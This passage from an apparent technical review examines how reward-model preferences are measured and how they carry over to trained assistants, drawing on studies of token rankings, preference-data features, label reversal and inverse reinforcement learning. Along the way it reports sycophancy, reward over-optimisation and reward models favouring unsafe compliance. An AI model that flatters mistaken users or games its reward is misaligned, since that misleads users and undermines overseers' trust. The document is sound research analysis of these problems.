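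The researchers calculated the median rank of each list's words for each model and prompt. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within them, was between 0.40 and 0.43. The differences are systematic, but the groups overlap considerably. If both groups followed normal curves with equal spread, a value drawn from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

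The reversal is the strongest evidence that these differences concern values. A reward model that scored "love" highly whatever the question would rank it high for both the best and the worst thing. A second dictionary, of five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as the best thing and lower as the worst, as expected if the two families differ in values. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the families went the same way for both questions. A general tendency to score those words higher or lower explains this pattern at least as well as a difference in values. For fairness, the difference on negative prompts was not statistically significant.

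Comparing the ten models can't establish that the underlying language model caused the differences, because the models also differ in other ways, such as size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings, and saved a copy every 1,000 training steps. The difference between the two families appeared in these models too.

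The saved copies show that, in the runs on about 77,000 preference pairs, training narrowed this difference until about a third of the way through, when it levelled off. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model did the opposite, raising its score for "families" and lowering it for "decision". The language models they were built on already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to 82 agency and communion nouns, both before and after being trained to follow instructions. A score computed from the ratio of the two language models' probabilities also showed the difference.

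The amount of preference data mattered more than its source. Christian and colleagues also trained models on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, and the final gap was smaller with more data. The estimate of roughly 100,000 pairs given earlier comes from these runs.

That estimate doesn't hold for every reward model. In an appendix, they repeated the training with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, and the resulting model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the others did not narrow during training, even at the largest amount of data, and may have grown. Two reward models from an outside developer, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, also showed a large gap after more than 630,000 training pairs, six times the amount that had been enough in the controlled runs. The developer used a training method designed to preserve the language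 model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. This is a guess, because no experiment compared the two training methods on the same data.

### From high-scoring words to an assistant's behaviour

Neither study trained a policy on a reward model. The only language model Christian and colleagues fine-tuned in 2026 was a version of Gemma that learned from 360 written examples to answer with words such as "authority" and "obedience". They used it to check a method for measuring differences between models, and no reward model was involved. They nevertheless claim "meaningful differences in downstream LLM behavior" in the main text. Their evidence is the ten highest-scoring tokens in each reward model. For Gemma-based models, an average of 5 of the ten were communion words and none were agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.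 These figures describe scores, and the claim about behaviour is inferred from them. Even if the inference is right, communion words outnumber agency words in the top ten for both families, so the results don't predict an assistant that cares more about freedom than about love.

They do support a narrower prediction. If developers trained the same policy twice, once with a Llama-based reward model and once with a Gemma-based one, the first version should name agency words more often than the second when asked for the greatest thing. The formula for the trained policy shows how large a shift to expect. In the 2025 results, the 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model scored "Freedom" 3.27 and "Love" 2.67, a gap of about 0.6. Suppose the reference model answers "Love" 90% of the time and "Freedom" 10%, and β = 0.5. Training would then multiply the odds of "Freedom" by about 3.3 and raise its share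 to 27%. "Love" would still be the usual answer, although the reward model scores it lower. Testing the prediction therefore requires comparing the policy with its reference model, because the most common answer after training could be misleading.

Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same model family, and Llama already leaned towards agency words before preference training. If an assistant built entirely from Llama favours freedom, the cause could be the reward model, the policy's starting point (the reference model) or both. Training the same policy separately with two different reward models would avoid this problem by keeping the starting point the same.

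The prediction could also fail because assistants seldom give one-word answers. Christian and colleagues looked for high-scoring longer answers by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score, since trying every combination would take too long. For the same prompt, the small Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" alone at 4.6 and "LOVE" between the asterisks that mark bold type at 9.0. The 22 highest-scoring single tokens differed by only 0.7 points, so formatting could easily outweigh the differences between words in this model's single-token ranking. Many of the highest-scoring longer answers were also ungrammatical strings that a policy with a KL penalty would be very unlikely to write.

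The 54 prompts don't remove this difficulty, because they are all versions of the same question. Consistent results across them show that the wording of that question hardly matters, but not what the reward model favours when a user asks whether to take a better job far from their family. A researcher could test that by writing full answers, some recommending the job and others recommending staying, matched for length, tone and quality of argument. If Llama-based models still favoured agency, they should score the answers recommending the job relatively higher than Gemma-based models do.

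### What a dataset can measure

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examines preference data rather than reward models, because a reward model's scores also depend on the underlying language model. It distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways the two answers in a pair tend to differ, from its expressed preferences, the differences that predict which answer people choose. If both answers in every pair agreed with the user, the dataset could not measure a preference for agreement, however many labels it contained, so finding no such expressed preference would not show that labellers were indifferent to agreement.

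Movva and colleagues looked for the differences between two answers without deciding in advance what those differences would be. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This restriction tends to produce features that people can recognise. A language model converted each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers subtracted one set from the other. The autoencoder learned to rebuild the result from 32 features, with about four active for each pair of answers.

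At this stage a feature is only a number, so another language model looked at five pairs in which that number was large and described what distinguished the answers, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, a further model used it to judge 300 new pairs. The researchers kept the feature only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values, which left about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after controlling for length.

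Researchers applied the method to seven datasets. Two of them, PRISM and Community Alignment, both told annotators to start conversations about values, but they can measure different preferences. PRISM collected answers from 21 language models, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, so its answers differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or offered practical steps. Researchers could run this part of the analysis before paying for any labels, and generate more varied answers if the existing ones don't differ in the attribute they want to study.

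The expressed preferences varied widely. The table gives some of the changes in win rate that Movva and colleagues estimated, in percentage points.

| Whose choices | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena visitors | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
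| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM annotators | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM annotators | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment annotators | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit users | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

A reward model trained on a single dataset should score answers higher or lower for these features, and a policy trained on that reward model should change accordingly. For instance, a policy trained on Chatbot Arena votes should refuse less often. The effect of combining datasets is harder to predict because the preferences in them can conflict. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it among Anthropic's crowdworkers. Individual annotators also disagree. Most people who labelled Community Alignment preferred lists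 to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and a reward model trained on everyone's choices would hide that minority's preference.

### Correlated features and inaccurate descriptions

These predictions assume that the features matter to people for the reasons their descriptions suggest. The large penalty for sustainability shows how this assumption can fail. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's question, so the annotators were apparently rejecting off-topic answers. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise off-topic answers, as intended, or to penalise sustainability in general. Both hypotheses predict the same choices in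 the existing data, but they would differ for a user who asks how to make a house more energy-efficient. Comparing the reward model's scores for relevant and evasive answers to that question would distinguish them without training a policy.

The descriptions are also imperfect. The average correlation between a feature's values and the judgements based on its description was 0.33, so a typical description leaves most of the variation in its feature unexplained. Still, the features that passed the check seem to capture something real. Some annotators of Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of those explanations matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. Three outside researchers also rated all 47 predictive features they examined as interpretable. But if a feature labelled "expresses uncertainty"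 mostly detects answers that dodge the question, developers who read the label would wrongly predict an overconfident assistant.

A list of features can also be incomplete. Movva and colleagues measured how well their features predicted choices on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Across five of the datasets, the features averaged 0.672, while reward models trained on the same data averaged 0.766. On Chatbot Arena the two were nearly equal, at 0.700 and 0.716. On the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers, the features scored only 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the features don't describe most of what the reward model used there.

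The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might dominate people's choices and the numbers representing each answer are unlikely to capture it. The method as they ran it therefore can't show whether labellers preferred answers that agreed with a user's factual mistake, which is an important omission for studying sycophancy. It also represents only the answers and not the prompt, although whether an answer agrees with a user depends on what the user said.

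The discovery method affects which hypotheses emerge. An earlier approach, Inverse Constitutional AI, prompts a language model to propose principles that would explain individual choices, then groups the proposals. On five of the datasets, 28 of its 50 leading features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 43 of 50 from the sparse autoencoders. The Inverse Constitutional AI features tended to be broad, such as directness, and none captured the Chatbot Arena visitors' preference for unsafe answers. If either method fails to find a preference, that is weak evidence that the labellers didn't have it.

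### Changing the labels

So far the features only correlate with people's choices. Movva and colleagues tested one of them, refusal, by changing a reward model's training data. They took the Chatbot Arena pairs in which one answer most clearly refused a request, usually a toxic one, and the other complied. Voters had mostly chosen the answer that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on the altered data.

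With the original labels, the reward model picked the right answer in 8.9% of the safety questions in *RewardBench 2*. With 1,000 labels reversed, it picked the right answer in 46.2%, while its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. A model that couldn't tell safe answers from unsafe ones would be guessing and should score about 25%, so the original score is hard to attribute to a lack of ability. The original model could evidently tell them apart to some extent and favoured the unsafe ones, and the experiment shows that the labels were a cause.

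The reversed labels could have taught the reward model to reward refusals, to penalise toxic content or both, because the answers in each pair differed in whether the assistant refused and in how toxic they were. These preferences were partly separate in the original votes. Answers that avoided sexual content lost votes even after the researchers controlled for refusals, and removing every pair that contained an explicit refusal did not change the effect. A reward model that simply rewards refusals would also give high scores for refusing harmless requests, so scoring such refusals would show how far it rewards refusing regardless of the request.

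This experiment also tested only the reward model and did not train a policy with it. The results support the prediction that a policy trained with the reversed labels would comply with fewer toxic requests than one trained with the original labels. But if the reference model already refused nearly all toxic requests, even the original labels might produce little change, because the model would give few compliant answers that training could make more common.

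### Explaining individual comparisons and named scores

Contrastive explanations work on a smaller scale, starting from a single pair of answers that a reward model has scored and looking for changes that would reverse their order. Suppose that, on the question about modern art, a warm answer that agrees with the user scores 0.8 points higher than a cool one that disagrees. A language model rewrites the cool answer in a warmer tone, which raises its score by 1 point and puts it ahead. Another rewrite keeps the cool tone but agrees with the user, which adds only 0.3 points. For this pair, warmth affects the score more than agreement does.

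This leads to an equally narrow prediction that, on similar prompts, a policy trained on this reward model should become warmer more readily than it becomes agreeable. Collecting many such explanations would show whether the pattern extends to other topics. The prediction fails if the rewrites change more than intended, as in the earlier exercise example, where an attempt to add sycophancy mostly added praise. It can also fail because the rewriting model produces answers the policy would never give.

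Some developers design reward models to be interpretable. ArmoRM, one of the ten models in both token studies, gives each answer 19 scores with names such as "helpfulness", "honesty" and "verbosity", then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. If the names are accurate, developers could predict how a policy would change when they gave one score more weight. An informal audit that was not peer reviewed casts doubt on such predictions. The scores for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94 across 1,600 answers, so raising the weight of one would largely reward the other.

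The same audit shows that testing whether a score matches its name can easily mislead. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, the answer that people chose had the higher verbosity score only 39% of the time. People may simply have preferred shorter answers, so this doesn't show that the score fails to measure verbosity. On 200 pairs from another dataset, chosen so that human ratings differed clearly in verbosity and little in anything else, the more verbose answer had the higher verbosity score 95% of the time. On pairs chosen in the same way for helpfulness, the more helpful answer had the higher helpfulness score 67% of the time and the higher safety score 71% of the time. A developer who gave the safety score more weight might therefore get a more helpful assistant and could mistake the result for evidence about safety.

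## Experiments that train or select a policy with the reward model

The claim that reversing the labels on refusals would change an assistant's behaviour is still only a prediction. The most direct way to test it is to train two copies of the same policy, one with each of two reward models that differ only in how they score the feature of interest, and count how often each trained policy shows that feature. Researchers can also skip the training and apply best-of-n with each reward model to the same set of answers. Either way, they need to know how often the reference model shows the feature for comparison.

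Published experiments usually either edit a reward model without training a policy on it, or train policies on reward models that differ in many ways at once.

### Removing one feature from the reward model

Comparing a trained policy with its reference model shows what training changed, but not which part of the reward changed it. To find that out, researchers need a second reward model as a control, in which the feature being tested no longer affects the score. In the earlier example, β is 0.5. The reference model agrees with mistaken users in 2% of its answers and is warm in 10%, and half of the agreeing answers are warm. The table gives the share of agreeing answers after training if only agreement or only warmth earns an extra point.

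| Reward model used for training | Agreement earns the point | Warmth earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% | 5% |
| Effect of agreement removed | 2% | 5% |
| Effect of warmth removed | 13% | 2% |

If agreement rose to 5% under the original reward model and still rose to 5% after its effect on the reward was removed, that would show that the reward had not come from agreement.

Bharadwaj and colleagues developed one way to make such a control. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used a language model to add it to the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned the reward model to keep preferring the original chosen answer. They did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Average scores on RewardBench stayed almost the same, so the fine-tuning doesn't seem to have damaged the reward models' general performance.

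The reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 39.4% of test pairs before the edits and 32.5% afterwards. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original reward models already chose the sycophantic answer less often than people did, and the edit widened this gap. Such an edited model could penalise sycophancy instead of ignoring it. A policy trained on it might agree less than the reference model, and comparing that policy with one trained on the original reward model would exaggerate how much the original favours agreement. Researchers can check for this before training a policy by testing whether the edited model gives equal average scores to answers that differ only in the feature.

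Fine-tuning can also change a reward model in ways unrelated to the feature. A fairer comparison would be with the original reward model fine-tuned for just as long on rewrites that don't change the feature.

Shapira and colleagues leave the network unchanged and subtract a penalty from the scores of agreeing answers. They derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above its level in the reference model. For a single prompt, it is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the average exponential weight of agreeing answers to that of other answers. In the example, if agreement earns the extra point, the penalty is 1 and cancels it. If warmth earns the point, the penalty is about 0.49, because agreeing answers are warm more often than others. This penalty holds agreement at 2% even though the reward model never rewarded agreement. A developer who wants to prevent sycophancy may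 not care about the difference, but a successful penalty doesn't show what the reward model values.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that could remove several features at once. It treats each text as generated by hidden variables, some of which correlate with people's preferences without causing them, and trains the reward model on the others. This would work as a control only if the method sorted the variables correctly.

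### Varying the strength of optimisation

If a reward model favours agreement, stronger optimisation should usually produce more of it. Testing this with best-of-n takes little compute, because researchers can draw and score one large set of answers, then calculate the result for many values of n. Suppose again that 2% of the reference model's answers agree. If every agreeing answer outscored every non-agreeing one, best-of-n would return an agreeing answer whenever it drew at least one. The share of agreeing answers returned would then be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 8% for n = 4, 28% for n = 16 and 73% for n = 64. If agreement were unrelated to the scores, the share would stay at 2%. A measured curve between these extremes shows how consistently the reward model ranks agreeing answers above the rest.

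Shapira and colleagues' formula for best-of-n is exact, unlike their formula for a trained policy, so incomplete training can't explain a difference between the predicted and actual best-of-n results.

More optimisation doesn't always move a feature in one direction. Suppose half of the reference model's answers agree with the user and the other half correct the user. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0 and 5% score 5, so their average is 0.25. With β = 4, training would reduce the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 47%. With β = 1, which allows more optimisation, the few answers that score 5 would raise the share to 75%. An experiment with one value of β could therefore show agreement either falling or rising, depending on the value chosen. In the earlier example, changing β never reversed the result because the reward model gave every agreeing answer the same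 bonus.

Strong optimisation can also make a policy worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied policies trained against imperfect reward models. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), optimising the learned reward can reduce performance on the goal the reward stands for. Later work found the same problem in methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model.

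In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the damage depends partly on the reward model's accuracy. They used a high-quality reward model in place of human judgement and called its score the true reward. When they trained a policy on a less accurate reward model for long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the reference model. In a test of values, results from very large n or very small β can therefore mislead, because the policy finds odd answers that reveal little about how the reward model scores ordinary ones.

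Over-optimisation is also a reason to measure the feature without using the reward model. In another comparison by Razin and colleagues, optimising against one reward model raised that model's score the most but didn't raise the true reward correspondingly, because the reward model was inaccurate. People can measure a feature by reading the answers, and so can a separate language model if it is asked a narrow question, such as whether an answer endorses the user's claim. Asking it which answer is better is riskier. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked this about pairs in which one answer was a sycophantic rewrite, language models chose the rewrite about 75–85% of the time and people about half the time.

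Training involves chance, so the same reward model can produce somewhat different policies. Razin and colleagues trained each policy three times and reported the spread. Repeated runs are needed even with a large sample of answers, because ten thousand answers from one policy give a precise estimate of how often that policy agrees but don't show how often a policy from another run would. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it leaves the policy unchanged, although the reward model may still differ from one training run to the next.

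### From the labels to the policy

A complete test would follow a feature from people's choices to the reward model's scores and then to the policy's behaviour. Bharadwaj and colleagues covered the first two stages. In 2,500 pairs from their reward models' training data, when only one answer contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then compared pairs rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but at −0.12 with people's. The reward models may have exaggerated slight imbalances in the labels, though the language models they were built from could also have contributed.

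The results for sycophancy show why a value hypothesis has to specify a range of prompts. Reward models and people favoured the sycophantic answer at similar rates but disagreed on about 40% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random. The reward models had therefore learned little about when people like agreement. A policy trained on such a model might agree with users about as often as people wanted, but on the wrong occasions.

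Shapira and colleagues continued to the third stage. They introduced biases into the preference data in several ways, measured whether the resulting reward models scored agreeing answers higher, and checked whether optimisation made the policy more sycophantic. The difference in scores predicted the direction of the change in sycophancy across the models and datasets they tried. This is strong support for using scores to predict behaviour, because they measured the scores separately from the behaviour.

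### Predicting results from benchmark scores

Training policies is expensive, so developers would like to predict the outcome from a reward model's benchmark score. Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on *RewardBench 2* do this. For best-of-n, they generated 16 answers to each prompt with one policy, used each of 113 reward models to select one, and graded the selected answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests. That correlation is strong, but the tests mostly measure ability, so it doesn't show that the benchmark predicts how sycophantic or warm the selected answers are.

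The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models, using β = 0.05. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and the best trained version exceeded 60.3, the score of a comparable model trained directly on preference data. A low benchmark score was a rough sign that the trained policy would perform poorly. But suitable reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about equally well.

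Some reward models with high benchmark scores improved the policy little or not at all because they came from a different lineage. The policy was a version of Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, while these reward models came from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both descend from the same Llama base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the effect. A smaller β of 0.0325 didn't remove it. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. The experiments used only one starting policy, and all 17 reward models shared its tokenizer, so the size of the effect could differ with other policies or tokenizers.

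Lineage also complicates the test proposed earlier for "freedom" and "love". If the policy is a Llama model, the Gemma-based reward model might train it badly for reasons unrelated to values. Researchers could check for this by repeating the comparison with a Gemma policy. If the reward models' preferences cause the difference, training with the Llama-based one should produce relatively more talk of freedom in both policies. If mismatched lineage causes it, each reward model should have less influence on the policy from the other family.

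Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to predict how well a policy would satisfy individual users. In each pair of answers in their benchmark, one follows a particular user's requirements and the other is designed to ignore them. Human raters gave the first kind at least 4.84 out of 5 for meeting those requirements and the second kind no more than 1.49. The two kinds differed less in general quality, with helpfulness averaging at least 4.89 for the first and between 4.30 and 4.55 for the second. A reward model could therefore choose correctly on some pairs by favouring the answer that is more helpful in general.

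Ma and colleagues conclude that performance on their benchmark "strongly correlates" with the quality of the policy's answers, but they tested only six reward models and a very small policy, with 0.5 billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With six reward models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The paper's narrow confidence intervals are for the accuracy of each reward model and don't account for the small number of models compared. The benchmark may be an improvement on the two older ones they tested, which had even lower correlations, but the experiment is too small to establish that it predicts policy quality well.

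### Being right for the right reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write a comparison of two answers before naming the better one. Researchers can check these explanations against a reference explanation, which they can't do with a model that returns only a number. The paper gives an example of a correct choice made for a bad reason. A user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but its explanation gives the answer's bullet points as the reason.

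Lai and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, separately with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B had given an unsound reason for 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

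They then calculated a score that counts a choice only if both the choice and the reason are right. On HelpSteer3, this score had a correlation of 0.947 with the average performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. The other two benchmarks showed a similar contrast.

These figures depend heavily on RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but gave very poor reasons, and the policy trained with it collapsed. Lai and colleagues print the averages for six other policies. Recalculated from those six, the correlation for accuracy is 0.81 on HelpSteer3 and about 0.65 on the other two benchmarks, while the correlation for the score based on reasons ranges from 0.81 to 0.92. The score based on reasons still predicts better, but by much less. All the policies started from Qwen3-8B, so the ranking might change with another starting model.

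A more controlled comparison in the same study varied only how the reward models learned. Using the same starting model and data, Lai and colleagues trained some to give the right label and others to give both the right label and a sound reason. At 8 billion parameters, the two versions were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 72.9% and 73.1%, but policies trained with the label-only version averaged 57.6, while those trained with the other averaged 59.7. At 14 billion parameters, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7. It is encouraging that the difference went the same way at both sizes, but the printed averages don't include the spread across repeated runs, and a gap of two points could partly reflect chance.

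What counts as a "sound reason" also depends heavily on another AI system, Google's Gemini-3-Pro. It wrote the reference explanations, using human reviews where they existed, and then judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them. Lai and colleagues checked its judgements against those of human annotators. Even so, an explanation may not describe what determined a model's choice. A reward model could learn to mention sympathy while still choosing answers for their bullet points. Researchers could test for this by adding bullet points to the less sympathetic answer and seeing whether the choice changed.

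### When the feature does not increase

A policy may fail to acquire a feature that the reward model favours because the reference model hardly ever produces it. Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user once in 10,000 answers. With β = 0.5, an extra point of reward for agreement would raise the rate only to about 7 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 answers would then have about an even chance of finding no agreement. Best-of-16 would do little better, since it can raise the rate to at most 16 in 10,000.

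Researchers can avoid this by measuring the reference model first and choosing prompts on which it sometimes shows the feature. They can also fine-tune it beforehand to show the feature more often. If it agreed in 20% of its answers, the same bonus would raise the share to 65%, which would be easy to detect. This modified experiment would show whether the reward model favours agreement, but not whether the original policy would have become more agreeable.

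Another reason is that the scores may differ too little to guide training. Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores vary across the answers a policy is likely to give to a prompt. The policy learns from differences between these scores, so it learns slowly when they are nearly equal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The theorem applies to the average of any reward function, including one that gives 1 to agreeing answers and 0 to all others. Low variance in the reward model's scores therefore limits how quickly agreeing answers can become more common. High variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, because the theorem sets only a minimum time.

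To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Five reward models trained on ArmoRM's preferences ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. The researchers made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had a variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. Training with this model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

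After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation may not hold generally, because it comes from a handful of reward models, including one that the researchers deliberately made accurate but slow. They also used small policies and short training runs, and their true reward came from a model whose scores don't always measure what their names suggest. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can rank a feature correctly but be ineffective at training a policy to produce it.

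Best-of-n can help explain such a failure, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If agreement rises under best-of-n but not after reinforcement learning, the reward model probably ranks agreeing answers higher, and training may have been too short or the gaps between scores too small. If agreement doesn't rise under best-of-n either, even though the reference model regularly produces agreeing answers, the result is stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

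A failure with one policy also doesn't predict failure with others. Razin and colleagues trained several starting policies with four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward varied between policies. If a reward model gives one excellent answer a high score and everything else a low one, training would reinforce that answer in a policy that sometimes gives it, but have almost no effect on a policy that never does. A policy may also be unable to produce the feature, which requires separate tests.

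### When the feature increases for another reason

A clear increase in a behaviour may also come from a reward for another feature that accompanies it. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), biases entered the preference data because the biased answers also tended to be better. The biases then appeared in the reward model's scores and grew under both training and best-of-n selection. Someone who looked only at the final policy might conclude that people had wanted the bias, when they had chosen the answers for their quality.

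Controls can rule out the accompanying traits that researchers think of, such as warmth in the case of agreement, but agreeing answers might also be shorter, more confident or easier to read. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked inside the policy to see which features preference training relied on. They froze a language model and trained a small added component to strengthen or weaken features found by a sparse autoencoder. They trained it directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. They then switched off groups of the component's adjustments and measured how much worse it fitted the preferences, using the same loss as in training.

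In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, switching off adjustments to style features, such as list formatting and punctuation, raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12. Switching off adjustments to features related to honesty, safety and ethics raised it to 2.63. In a model with 9 billion parameters, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style adjustments and to 2.67 without the honesty, safety and ethics adjustments, even though the style group contained fewer features. If such a policy became both tidier and more honest, the tidiness would probably account for more of how well it fit the preferences.

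The results measure success on the training objective, so they don't show how much either group affected users. An automated system sorted the features using written descriptions, and it didn't always agree with human sorting. The added component may also have learned something unusual. The larger model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 75.7% to zero, while a version with ordinary training of all its parameters scored 77.8%. Ordinary training may therefore rely on different features. Researchers would need to repeat the test with a policy trained on a separate reward model to learn which features that model had rewarded.

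## Working backwards from behaviour to the reward

Researchers outside a company can often study an assistant but not the reward model used to train it. They can still compare the trained policy with its reference model and estimate what reward would account for the change. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which robotics researchers used for years before anyone applied it to language models.

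This method starts from the implicit reward described earlier, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. The result therefore depends on choosing the right reference model. If an outsider compares a released assistant with a much earlier version, the recovered reward will also reflect whatever else the developers did in between, such as fine-tuning on written examples.

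### Why rare tokens mislead

A language model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including many thousands it would never choose as an answer. Christian and colleagues (2026) point out that these tokens can dominate the log-ratio. Training might raise the probability of a fragment of computer code from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million. Nobody using the model would notice, but the fragment is now 10,000 times as likely, so it appears to have a very large reward.

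Their correction multiplies the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under the reference model and q is its probability under the trained policy. They call the result the mixture-weighted log-ratio. The table compares the code fragment with a common word whose probability rises from 10% to 40%.

| | Common word | Code fragment |
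|---|---|---|
| Probability before, p | 0.10 | 0.000000000001 |
| Probability after, q | 0.40 | 0.00000001 |
| Log-ratio | 1.39 | 9.21 |
| Average probability | 0.25 | 0.000000005 |
| Mixture-weighted log-ratio | 0.35 | 0.00000005 |

With β = 0.5, the implicit rewards would be 0.69 for the word and 4.61 for the fragment. (In Christian and colleagues' formula for the trained policy, β is the inverse of the β used here, so their 2 is 0.5 here.) The mixture-weighted score omits β because it would scale every token's score equally, leaving the ranking unchanged.

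The correction removes the junk, but the result is no longer a reward. Suppose one word rises from 40% to 50% and another from 1% to 4%. The second word's log-ratio is about six times as large, so its implicit reward is much higher, but its mixture-weighted score is only 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the first. The score shows which words account for most of the visible change, and it can rank a strongly rewarded answer low because the answer is still uncommon. This is a drawback for studying sycophancy if the reference model seldom agrees with mistaken users.

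### A check with ten planted words

Christian and colleagues tested whether the score detects a known change by using the Gemma model mentioned earlier, which they had fine-tuned to name one of ten words about authority as the best thing in the world. It gave one of these words in response to each of nine prompts kept out of training. They then tried eight ways of scoring the difference between this model and the original.

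When the test prompts had the same formatting as the training prompts, four of the eight measures placed all ten words in their top ten. With different formatting, the detailed results show the mixture-weighted log-ratio tied for first place with a version that weights by q alone, although the main text reports that it outperformed every other measure. Christian and colleagues preferred the mixture-weighted version because swapping the two models reverses its ranking, which makes it easier to interpret as a direction from one model to the other. Of ten lists of moral words, it gave a score above zero only to the one containing the planted words.

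This was an easy test because fine-tuning had made the ten words the model's usual answers. It shows that the score can identify words that training made much more common, but not that the score can recover a reward.

Christian and colleagues also calculated what reward would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39. This matches the difference they had found between reward models built from the two families. But Meta did not make Llama by training Gemma on a reward, so finding an implicit reward is not evidence that a reward model existed.

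*Beyond Imitation* (2025) also recovers rewards from models trained only to imitate written examples. It shows that, under standard assumptions, the log-probability of each token equals the task reward plus a potential-based shaping term. A high recovered reward for the words "you're right" may therefore partly reflect the value of what follows them, as in the earlier example of the opening and the verdict.

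### Learning a reward from whole answers

Listing every possible answer is feasible for single tokens but not for paragraphs. For paragraphs, researchers sample answers from both models and train a network to score the trained policy's answers higher than the other model's.

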